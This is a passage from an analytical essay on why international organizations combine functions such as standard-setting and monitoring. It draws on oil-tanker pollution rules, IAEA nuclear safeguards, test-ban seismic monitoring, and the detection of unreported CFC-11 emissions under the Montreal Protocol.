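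Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore paid more attention to the staff. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argued that international bureaucracies have authority of their own because governments regard them as expert and impartial. Officials can use this authority to define problems in ways that call for more of their services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) began by lending to countries with temporary shortages of foreign currency. Its economists came to see domestic policy as a cause of the shortages, and the IMF set loan conditions on matters such as government budgets. Barnett and Finnemore did not assume that such growth improves an organization's work, and also studied how bureaucratic habits produce failures.

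However, many organizations don't expand in this way. ISO still leaves certification to others, and CERN has never become a regulator. Haas himself lost confidence in the general theory and in 1975 published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Koremenos and colleagues doubt that bureaucracies have much independence, since states rarely let international institutions become important actors in their own right. They accept that institutions evolve, but they attribute each stage to deliberate choices by states. The rival accounts are difficult to separate because both can explain a case in which officials propose an inspectorate and governments pay for it.

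### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about when an organization gains functions, who asks for them and what happens afterwards. The predictions about complementarity follow partly from Milgrom and Roberts's result that if a change favours one of several complementary activities, people who choose well will tend to increase the others too.

| Explanation | When functions arrive | Effect on performance | Who asks |
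|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Together, or soon after one becomes cheaper or more useful | Each function achieves more than it would alone | Governments that want the rules to work |
| Shared costs | When staff, equipment or access are underused | Similar results at lower cost | Budget officials and managers |
| Issue linkage | In one package, when states negotiate or renegotiate | More states join, but the functions may work no better | States that would lose from part of the deal |
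| Gradual expansion | One at a time, often after a failure exposes a gap | Uncertain | Staff, experts and interest groups |

ICAO's safety audits fit several rows of the table. ICAO set standards for about half a century without systematically checking whether countries followed them. In 1992 the United States began using those standards to assess foreign aviation authorities itself. ICAO started voluntary assessments in 1996 and mandatory audits in 1999. The long delay is consistent with gradual expansion, but much of the pressure came from a powerful government, which the bureaucratic version of that explanation does not predict. The audits may also have spared countries some duplicate assessments, which would fit the shared-cost explanation. And the standards presumably became more useful once someone checked compliance. The timing alone cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

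Intellectual property is a clearer case. The World Intellectual Property Organization would have been the obvious place for new rules on patents. Koremenos and colleagues say that the countries producing most of the world's patents chose the WTO because it had better enforcement. Those countries evidently thought that rules would be more valuable alongside a working system for settling disputes, which is consistent with complementarity. The governments that moved the issue to the WTO expected to benefit, so their choice is good evidence that the combination served them but weak evidence that it served everyone else.

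### From "found together" to "work better together"

A combination of functions can be common without being successful. Governments probably have a reason for repeatedly putting standards and monitoring in the same organization, but the reason may be that some problems call for more of every function, whether or not the functions help one another.

Standard-setting and monitoring can cluster in the same organizations even if neither makes the other more likely, because organizations that deal with more dangerous problems may be more likely to do each. In a hypothetical set of 500 organizations, 100 deal with very dangerous problems, and each of these has an 80 percent chance of setting standards and, independently, an 80 percent chance of monitoring. The other 400 deal with milder problems and each have a 20 percent chance of doing either, again independently. On average, 160 organizations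 set standards, 160 monitor and 80 do both, so half of the standard-setters monitor, compared with 32 percent of all the organizations.

Functions may well end up in the same organization because they respond to the same problem. Koremenos and Raustiala estimate that monitoring is much more likely when governments cannot easily see whether others comply, which shows that the problem governments face affects which functions they choose. If the same problem also leads them to write more precise standards, precise standards and monitoring will appear together whether or not they help each other.

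Economists have the same difficulty when they study consumers. *Stochastic Complementarity* (Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü, 2014) quotes a description of clustering as perhaps the most common test for complementarity, then shows how unreliable it can be, using figures on readers of *The Washington Post* over five days. About 14 percent of people read both the printed and online editions, 45 percent read only the printed one, 4 percent only the online one and 37 percent neither. Online readers were more likely than others to read the printed paper, so a test based on correlation classifies the editions as complements. But far more people read just one edition than read both, so a test that compares those two groups classifies them as substitutes. People who love news may read both editions even if neither makes the other more valuable.

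Evidence on performance is better than evidence on clustering, but it has a similar weakness. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape* followed European firms from 1992 to 1996. Except for information technology, piecemeal changes brought little benefit, while firms that adopted the full set of innovations tended to perform well. Milgrom and Roberts would expect this pattern, but it could also arise if the best managers both adopted more innovations and ran their firms better in other ways.

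Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, explain that common tests of whether two practices complement each other can give the wrong answer. This can happen when firms that get unusually high returns from one practice also tend to get them from the other, for reasons a researcher cannot observe. Several tests may be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

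The bias can also make combining activities look worse than it is. Klein and Lien review studies from the 1990s that found diversified firms had lower stock market values than specialized ones. In one study, the gap in Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, averaged 0.35 for firms with two lines of business and 0.49 for those with five or more. Later researchers found that firms that already had low values were more likely to diversify. Correcting for this reduced the gap substantially and sometimes reversed it. A comparison of international organizations could go wrong in the same way if governments tended to give extra functions to bodies that were already struggling.

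A convincing test needs something that makes one function more or less attractive without directly affecting the other. In *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang used differences in income tax between regions of Canada. Where tax rates rise steeply with income, bonuses are worth less to employees, so firms have less reason to offer performance pay. The tax has no obvious direct effect on who makes decisions inside a firm. If delegation also varies with the tax, it is most likely because the two practices are complementary. Hong, Kueng and Yang report systematic evidence that they are complementary.

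Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the four functions of international organizations. Cheaper satellite images might offer one, because they help governments monitor forests much more than laboratories. If standards for forests then became more precise than standards in fields where satellites are of little use, that would be evidence that monitoring and standards are complementary, though not that one organization should perform both.

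## How research and standards make verification possible

Without a statistical test, the best evidence of how the functions affect one another comes from the histories of particular regimes. Verification, which means judging whether a party has kept its word, depends on several earlier steps. Someone has to find out what causes the harm and what traces it leaves, negotiators have to write a rule about something that inspectors can observe, and the inspectors have to observe it. Governments have gone through these steps for oil tankers, nuclear material and nuclear tests, though their first attempt with tankers failed.

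### Oil tankers

Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their cargo filled some of their empty tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) puts the clinging oil at about 0.4 percent of the cargo. That comes to 400 tons on an average voyage, and a million tons or more a year for all tankers.

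Governments first tried to limit the discharges. A 1954 convention banned oily discharges near coasts, and the later convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, sets three limits. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the whole voyage, it may release no more oil than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

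The third limit is by far the strictest. At 60 litres a mile, a captain could legally spread all 400 tons over a voyage of roughly 7,800 miles. But a tanker that leaves 400 tons of residue carries about 100,000 tons of cargo, so the third limit allows it to discharge less than 7 tons. Crews could meet this limit with load on top, a method that oil companies led by Shell had introduced. They let the oil float to the surface in one tank, drained the water from underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. Careful crews could also save about $17,000 a voyage in oil that they would otherwise have thrown away.

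The limits were very hard to check. A patrol pilot can see a slick, but has to be in the right place at the right time and then connect the slick to a ship. Nobody can measure litres per mile by looking at the water. The third limit seemed easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue, and an inspector only had to look inside. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting countries, and few of these countries inspected the tanks, since they had little reason to delay their customers' ships over oil on other countries' beaches.

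Even when someone detected a violation, punishment was rare. Outside coastal waters, the case usually went to the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. Many owners register ships in countries that earn fees from registration and have little interest in prosecuting. Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, cites a Dutch study of North Sea violations that other countries had reported to flag states. The flag states investigated 17 percent of them, and only 6 percent ended in a conviction and a fine. The fines were generally too small to change anyone's conduct.

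MARPOL also has a different kind of rule, which requires tankers to carry certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks have their own pumps and pipes and never hold oil, so the ballast water stays clean. In crude oil washing, the crew sprays the cargo tanks with crude oil while unloading. The spray dissolves the residue, which goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

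An inspector can check for this equipment on any day the ship is in port. Before then, the shipyard has to build the tanks, and the flag state's surveyors, or a private classification society acting for the flag state, examine the ship and issue a certificate. According to the EPA, the US environmental agency, every oil tanker of 150 gross tons or more must pass a series of surveys of its structure and equipment. Officials in the ports a tanker visits then check the certificate. They normally have to accept it, but they can look further if the ship clearly doesn't match it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave American inspectors guidance on the new equipment. A port can also detain a ship that fails, which costs the owner money every day and doesn't depend on a court in the flag state.

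Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten large tankers had the equipment required for their age. Nobody could calculate an equally reliable rate for the discharge limits, because most discharges went unseen and the Dutch figures cover only violations that someone had noticed. In a book on the subject, Mitchell titled the chapter on discharge limits "a failed strategy" and the one on equipment "a successful strategy".

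This is unusually good evidence because both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and owners had strong economic reasons to break either one. If anything, cost should have made owners more likely to comply with the discharge limits, since segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage and brought the owner no economic benefit. Most shipping states had also opposed the tank requirement.

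The cause of the difference is still in question. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that differences between the underlying problems can distort comparisons between treaties. Comparing two rules in one regime removes much of this difficulty. But a captain can dump oil on any night of any voyage, whereas an owner decides about tanks once, in front of a shipyard and a surveyor, so some of the success came from leaving fewer chances to cheat. Mitchell accepts this, and lists preventing violations among the reasons the equipment rules worked, along with greater transparency, credible sanctions and the use of existing inspection systems.

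The U.S. Naval Institute (1976) wrote that putting the new convention into effect would require solving technical problems of construction and equipment and turning broad schemes into specific applications. Research contributed rather untidily, with much of the most useful knowledge coming from the failure of the earlier rules. According to *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993), the United States could draw on more than fifteen years' experience of failed policies when it pushed for a stronger regime.

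### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, but no instrument can measure whether a government intends to keep that promise. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, written in the early 1970s, gives the agency the narrower task of detecting in good time whether a state has diverted "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agreement doesn't define how much is significant or how soon is timely, so the agency and its advisers later set figures for both.

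A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how quickly the agency aims to detect that this amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
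| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The quantities come from weapons physics, and the deadlines from chemistry and engineering. Each deadline roughly follows the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. A state could shape plutonium metal within weeks, but it would first have to enrich low-enriched uranium further.

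Inspectors can plan their work from these numbers. If a store holds 30 kg of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium, it needs a check about once a month. A pond of spent fuel needs one every three months, and a factory making low-enriched fuel needs one every year. The agency adjusts these intervals when cameras can do part of the work, or when it has broader assurances about the country. It can also use the goals in diplomacy. When access to Iran's facilities stopped after military attacks on them, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium was one month.

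The checks begin with bookkeeping. Over a given period, the operator of a plant calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but the staff measure 247 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on how accurately they can measure. If the standard error of the whole calculation is 2.4 kg, inspectors can investigate any gap above 4 kg. They will then catch a loss of 8 kg about 95 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing. The gap of 3 kg would not trigger an investigation.

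At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 percent is 80 kg. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors would have to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. The rule is the same as at the smaller plant, but an annual balance can't verify compliance with it here. Inspectors have to draw up balances more often, use better instruments, and rely on cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved the material since the last measurement.

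Critics have long argued that the significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and later designs need less. If the critics are right, inspectors could meet every goal while a state diverted enough for a weapon. A lower figure would be safer, but inspectors would need more accurate measurements or more visits to detect the smaller loss. The significant quantity is probably best understood as a compromise between what physicists know about bombs and what inspectors can measure at a price governments will pay.

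Bookkeeping also misses whatever a state has not declared, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Laboratory research helped the IAEA look for undeclared work. Nuclear work sheds particles too small to see, which settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, where analysts find single particles and measure the proportions of their isotopes. If a state says a plant enriches uranium to 4 percent but dust from the plant contains particles at 60 percent, the state has to explain the difference.

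Such analysis had already shown that a North Korean declaration was wrong. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the separation took place. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations.

But a laboratory is of little use if inspectors can't collect samples. Under the older agreements, routine inspections mostly covered agreed points in declared facilities. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It also lets inspectors visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The IAEA used this kind of access to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, as it reported in 2025.

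In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The IAEA reports that its field work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

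These figures measure effort. The agency's annual conclusions are a better guide to what the effort achieves, and they depend heavily on which rules a state has accepted. A table from JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, gives the results for 2024:

| Agreements in force | States | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Declared material in peaceful use | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocol | 137 | 75 | 61 | 1 |
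| Comprehensive safeguards only | 45 | 0 | 31 | 14 |

No state without the Additional Protocol received the broader conclusion. Many states with the protocol did not receive it either, because the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities (Energy Jobline, 2025).

The 15 states in the last column have little or no nuclear material and still use an old agreement that suspends most of the usual checks. A year earlier, the IAEA had drawn conclusions for every state in both groups. It now says that the limits of the old agreement no longer allow it to do so. The agency stopped judging these 15 states because their rules don't let it collect enough evidence, which doesn't imply that any of them changed its conduct.

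The nuclear industry is also moving towards something like the tanker rules. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) describes "Safeguards by Design", guidance that asks designers to plan for inspection before they build a plant. This can make verification easier and spare the operator expensive changes later. But because it is only guidance, a designer who ignores it faces no penalty comparable to the detention of a tanker.

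### Nuclear tests

Scientists built and tried out much of the measuring system for the comprehensive test ban before governments agreed on the ban. After the partial ban of 1963, only underground tests remained legal, and the main way to detect those from a distance is to record the waves they send through the earth. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although governments had never built the global network that experts had proposed.

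Detecting a shock is easier than identifying its cause, since earthquakes are common. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, while an explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. When the first waves to arrive are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion. Depth also helps distinguish them, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can dig a test shaft.

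In March 1976 Sweden submitted papers on international monitoring to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 July the conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work on the idea, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. The group met once or twice a year until 1996, and scientists from more than 50 countries took part. Everything it adopted needed unanimous agreement. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

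The group organized three large trials:

- In 1984, stations sent short summaries of their readings over the World Meteorological Organization's communications network.
- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, which four experimental data centres analysed.
- From 1995, a single centre processed data from a worldwide network. *GSETT 3*, a paper written while the group was planning this trial, called it an operationally realistic test of collecting, distributing and processing data quickly.

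The last trial was in effect a prototype for the monitoring network in the treaty that opened for signature in 1996. The two share a basic design, with primary stations that send data continuously, auxiliary stations that send it on request, and one international data centre. Negotiators could judge from experience whether such a network would work, because their own countries' scientists had been running one.

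The experts' research ensured that ignorance about seismic monitoring was not a reason to refuse a ban when governments finally wanted one, but it did not produce the treaty. The experts had worked for almost eighteen years before governments began serious negotiations in 1994, after the Cold War had ended.

The treaty network has 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories. Besides seismic stations, it includes underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and filters that collect radioactive particles and gases. Its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first yielded less than one kiloton, and the network was far from complete at the time. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in Global Issues' *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) that monitoring capabilities far exceeded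 original expectations. Kimball's organization campaigns for the treaty, but the record on North Korea supports his claim. Very small explosions remain difficult to detect, as do explosions that a state muffles by setting them off in a large underground cavity.

Research has continued since 1996, partly because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle about 36 kilometres across. Seismic waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so an analyst who uses average speeds can misplace an explosion by more than 36 kilometres and send inspectors to the wrong area. In 1999 Ringdal led an international effort to correct the network's locations for these differences. Accurate locations can also clear a state of suspicion. In August 1997 some American officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya,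 but seismologists placed the event under the sea, about 100 kilometres away.

Science also benefits from the network. The US National Science Foundation (1996) noted that the stations it helped pay for also help reduce earthquake hazards and study the Earth's interior. In *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the National Academies expected similar uses for data from the other technologies.

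All this happens under a treaty that is not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. A preparatory organization runs the network and sends the data to the states that have signed. But it cannot send inspectors, and the council that would consider their findings does not yet exist.

The lack of inspections matters most when the physical evidence is incomplete. Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but confirming that it was nuclear usually requires detecting radioactive material. After North Korea's 2009 test, the monitoring network detected none. There was little doubt that the test was nuclear because North Korea had announced it. If North Korea had denied it, only an inspection could have settled the question. For now, each government has to decide for itself whether an explosion was nuclear.

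### How strong the dependence is

Failures early in the process are easy to underestimate. Suppose verification needs three things. Researchers must correctly identify what to look for, negotiators must write a rule precise enough to apply, and inspectors must get good measurements. If each succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all three succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

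Verification works only about half the time, even though each step looks fairly reliable. Perfect measurements would raise the chance of success to 0.64, because the other two steps could still fail. If the rule is useless, the chance is zero however good the instruments are.

Improving the weakest step usually helps most. If the rule works with probability 0.4 and the other two steps with 0.8, adding 0.1 to the rule raises the overall chance from 0.256 to 0.32, while adding 0.1 to the measurements raises it only to 0.288. When the rule is the weakest step, governments should rewrite it, as governments eventually did in the tanker regime, though disappointing verification may tempt them to hire more inspectors instead.

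The steps are unlikely to be independent, because governments that care about a problem may pay for research, negotiate carefully and also admit inspectors. If the three steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 0.8. In the worst case, where failures never coincide, it would be 0.4. The figure of 0.512 is an illustration, and nobody has measured these probabilities for a real regime.

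Backups also raise the chance of success. If inspectors have two independent methods, each with a 0.8 chance of working, at least one works with probability 0.96, and the overall chance rises to about 0.61. This is a good reason for the IAEA to use accounts, seals, cameras and samples together. But a backup for one step doesn't make up for a failure at another. Although the IAEA has many measuring methods, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place.

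### What checkable rules leave out

If verification depends on how a rule is written, negotiators have a reason to choose rules that inspectors can check. That is often sensible, but the easiest activity to check may not be the one that does the harm. The partial test ban, for example, left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand of them after it. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons.

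Safeguards have a similar gap. They concentrate on nuclear material because inspectors can weigh it, seal it and find traces of it. A team that designs a warhead on computers, or tests the warhead's conventional explosives, may use no nuclear material. Even under the Additional Protocol, states are asked to declare research on the fuel cycle but not research on weapons. The usual defence is that material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so controlling it is enough. That is a reasonable bet, but a state that has already done the design work will need less time once it decides to divert material.

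The evidence on tankers is mixed. Szepes reports estimates that ships released 2 million tons of oil a year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons by 2007, and credits MARPOL with the fall. MARPOL probably deserves some of the credit, although the two estimates may not use the same methods. But in 2002 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, drew attention to a study that estimated illegal discharges from routine operations at more than eight times the *Exxon Valdez* spill every year, which would be at least 280,000 tons. Segregated ballast tanks do not reduce the oily water that collects in the engine rooms of ships of every kind.

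The value of a narrow rule depends on how much harm it covers and how many people obey it. Suppose an equipment rule covers 40 percent of the harm, 95 percent of owners comply, and the harm is spread evenly among owners. The rule then prevents 38 percent of the harm. A discharge rule that covers 90 percent of the harm but achieves only 30 percent compliance prevents 27 percent. The narrow rule is better here, though most of the harm continues. The broad rule would be better if its compliance rose above about 42 percent. Negotiators who look only at compliance rates will miss this change, because the narrow rule has the higher rate in both cases.

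Governments can sometimes use both kinds of standard. MARPOL kept the discharge limits when it added the equipment rules, and it also requires crews to keep records of what they do with their oil, which inspectors can read in port. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* describes the *Longshore*, a cargo ship that had the required separator on board, but whose crew bypassed it and discharged oily water. In August 2022 the ship's chief engineer and the company managing the ship were convicted in the United States of keeping false and incomplete records of the discharge.

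## How research findings strengthen or weaken standards

Research can also lead governments to change a rule they have adopted, or reveal that someone is breaking it. It has done both under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But under the whaling convention, an exception for research let Japan kill thousands of whales after governments had cut the commercial catch limit to zero.

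### Tightening the ozone rules

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. The first treaty on ozone depletion, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed governments only to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

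The negotiators expected to revise these limits. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess them at least every four years, using information from panels of experts. Like the IPCC, the Scientific Assessment Panel mostly reviews work that others have published on the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. A second panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on substitutes and their costs, with the help of more than 150 volunteer experts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

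After an assessment, the parties can tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, though the parties have never had to vote. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, even those that opposed it. Adding a new substance is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it.

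Adjustments soon made the treaty much stricter. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Other adjustments were much smaller. In December 1995 the parties lowered a cap on HCFCs, which industry used as temporary substitutes for CFCs. Part of the cap was a percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, and the parties cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cites the Article 6 assessments as the basis for the decision. The new figure took effect eight months later.

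Scientific alarm contributed to these changes, but Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology panel, whose industry experts worked out how companies could do without CFCs. Governments found it easier to set an early deadline once they knew that companies could meet it.

Governments report on their own compliance with the limits. Under Article 7 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, each party must send the secretariat annual figures for its production of each controlled substance and state separately how much went into making other chemicals. A committee of governments reviews possible breaches, but the treaty provides no inspectors to look for secret factories. A government that doesn't know about an illegal factory, or doesn't want to admit to one, can report zero.

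### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 widely to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty required all countries to end it by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so emissions should have declined gradually. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that emissions rose instead.

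The evidence came from air samples that NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, collects at remote sites. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0. Researchers can estimate emissions from such figures because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

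The atmosphere held a little over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 90,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total fell by only 23,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 67,000. A more careful version of this calculation gave average emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

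Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. Demolition crews might have been breaking up more old foam, but the share of CFC-11 escaping from old products would have had to double in 15 years, which the researchers thought improbable. Changes in the winds that carry the gas to the upper atmosphere were a more serious possibility, but in their simulations these could account for at most half of the increase. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced this.

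Air measurements at Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, gave a clue to the source. After 2012, autumn air that contained more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of other industrial gases, which come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, but they could not identify the country.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search with frequent readings from two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They simulated how weather carries pollution plumes and found the pattern of emissions that best matched the readings, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces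 of Shandong and Hebei.

The increase in emissions from eastern China is a little over half of the estimated global increase. If winds produced half of the apparent global increase, eastern China could account for the rest. Otherwise, a good part of the new emissions came from somewhere else, and nobody has established where.

Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent (±30 percentage points) of the decline from the 2014–2017 average. The fall came before the pandemic, so the economic slowdown of 2020 cannot have caused it.

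China announced tougher inspections after the 2018 paper, and these probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions. But part of the decline may have begun before the paper appeared in May 2018. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, started to fall in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, and CFC-11 production there seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018.

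### Why the air samples worked as a check

The networks that took these measurements exist to study the atmosphere, not to judge whether countries are keeping their commitments. The test-ban network, by contrast, grew out of two decades of planning for that purpose. But CFC-11 is an easy gas to check. It has no natural source, so all of it is man-made. It survives for about half a century and spreads around the world, so scientists can detect a large release without the permission of the country responsible. Because legal production was zero, any sustained rise that emissions from old foam and changes in the winds could not explain pointed to a breach.

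The atmospheric research also used different information from the official reports, in which governments add up what their factories say they made. Atmospheric scientists measure what escaped into the air, so a false production report doesn't change their measurements in Hawaii.

But air samples could trace the emissions only to two provinces. Finding out which companies were responsible, and whether officials knew, took investigators on the ground. Within weeks of the 2018 paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, was looking into Chinese foam makers, and it reported widespread illegal use (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). Chinese inspectors closed some illegal factories, but the production they found was small compared with the emissions. The treaty's members asked their panels for more studies and did not formally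 find any country in breach.

It was also hard to estimate from the samples how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Estimates of unreported production for 2013–2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Foam made with this CFC-11 will leak for decades. Scientists took about five years to confirm and publish the rise, and by then much of the foam was already in buildings.

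### A few stations and who pays for them

The Conversation (2019) pointed out gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions. Rigby's team could study eastern China because two suitable stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of Asia, Africa and South America have no such station.

The gaps also matter for HFCs. Outside reviewers of NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory noted that about 60 percent of global HFC emissions do not appear in the reports that developed countries file under the UN climate convention. Developing countries have no duty to file the same reports, so the difference does not prove cheating. But with so few stations near the likely sources, nobody can tell how much of it has an innocent explanation. How to handle such discrepancies was one of the more contentious issues at the Montreal Protocol's 2025 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary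 report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

Funding for existing stations is not secure either. NOAA runs one of the two networks that measure these gases worldwide, and the other, AGAGE, relies on NASA and agencies in several other countries. The same reviewers wrote in 2024 that NOAA's main observatories had "no redundancy" and that one or two senior scientists were managing its calibration work. They urged the agency to hire more people. NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory replied in *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations* (2026) that dismissals, retirements and budget cuts had since moved it in the opposite direction.

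Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that a pause in federal grants led to furloughs at the laboratory in April 2026, and that staff returned only after the government released the money on April 16. The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would end funding for the laboratory's network. NOAA's administrator said that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices. Congress had refused to close NOAA's research office the year before, and a Senate draft bill released in November 2026 would also keep it open, according to Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026). The bill still has to pass both houses and be signed by the president.

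The network will therefore probably survive, but the treaty's 198 parties have little say in whether it does. One government's budget dispute could interrupt the measurements they rely on, and nobody could collect the missed air samples later.

The parties have slowly started to fill the gaps. At their 2025 meeting they set aside $100,000 to evaluate new sites (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/1*). Advisers have since identified ten possible locations, and Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have offered to host stations. The European Union is raising 4.5 million euros and hopes to pay for at least three. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, will also support pilot projects. In November 2026 governments gave the fund $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), but the technology panel's first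 estimate of its needs for the next three years had started at $1.28 billion, so stations may have to compete with other projects.

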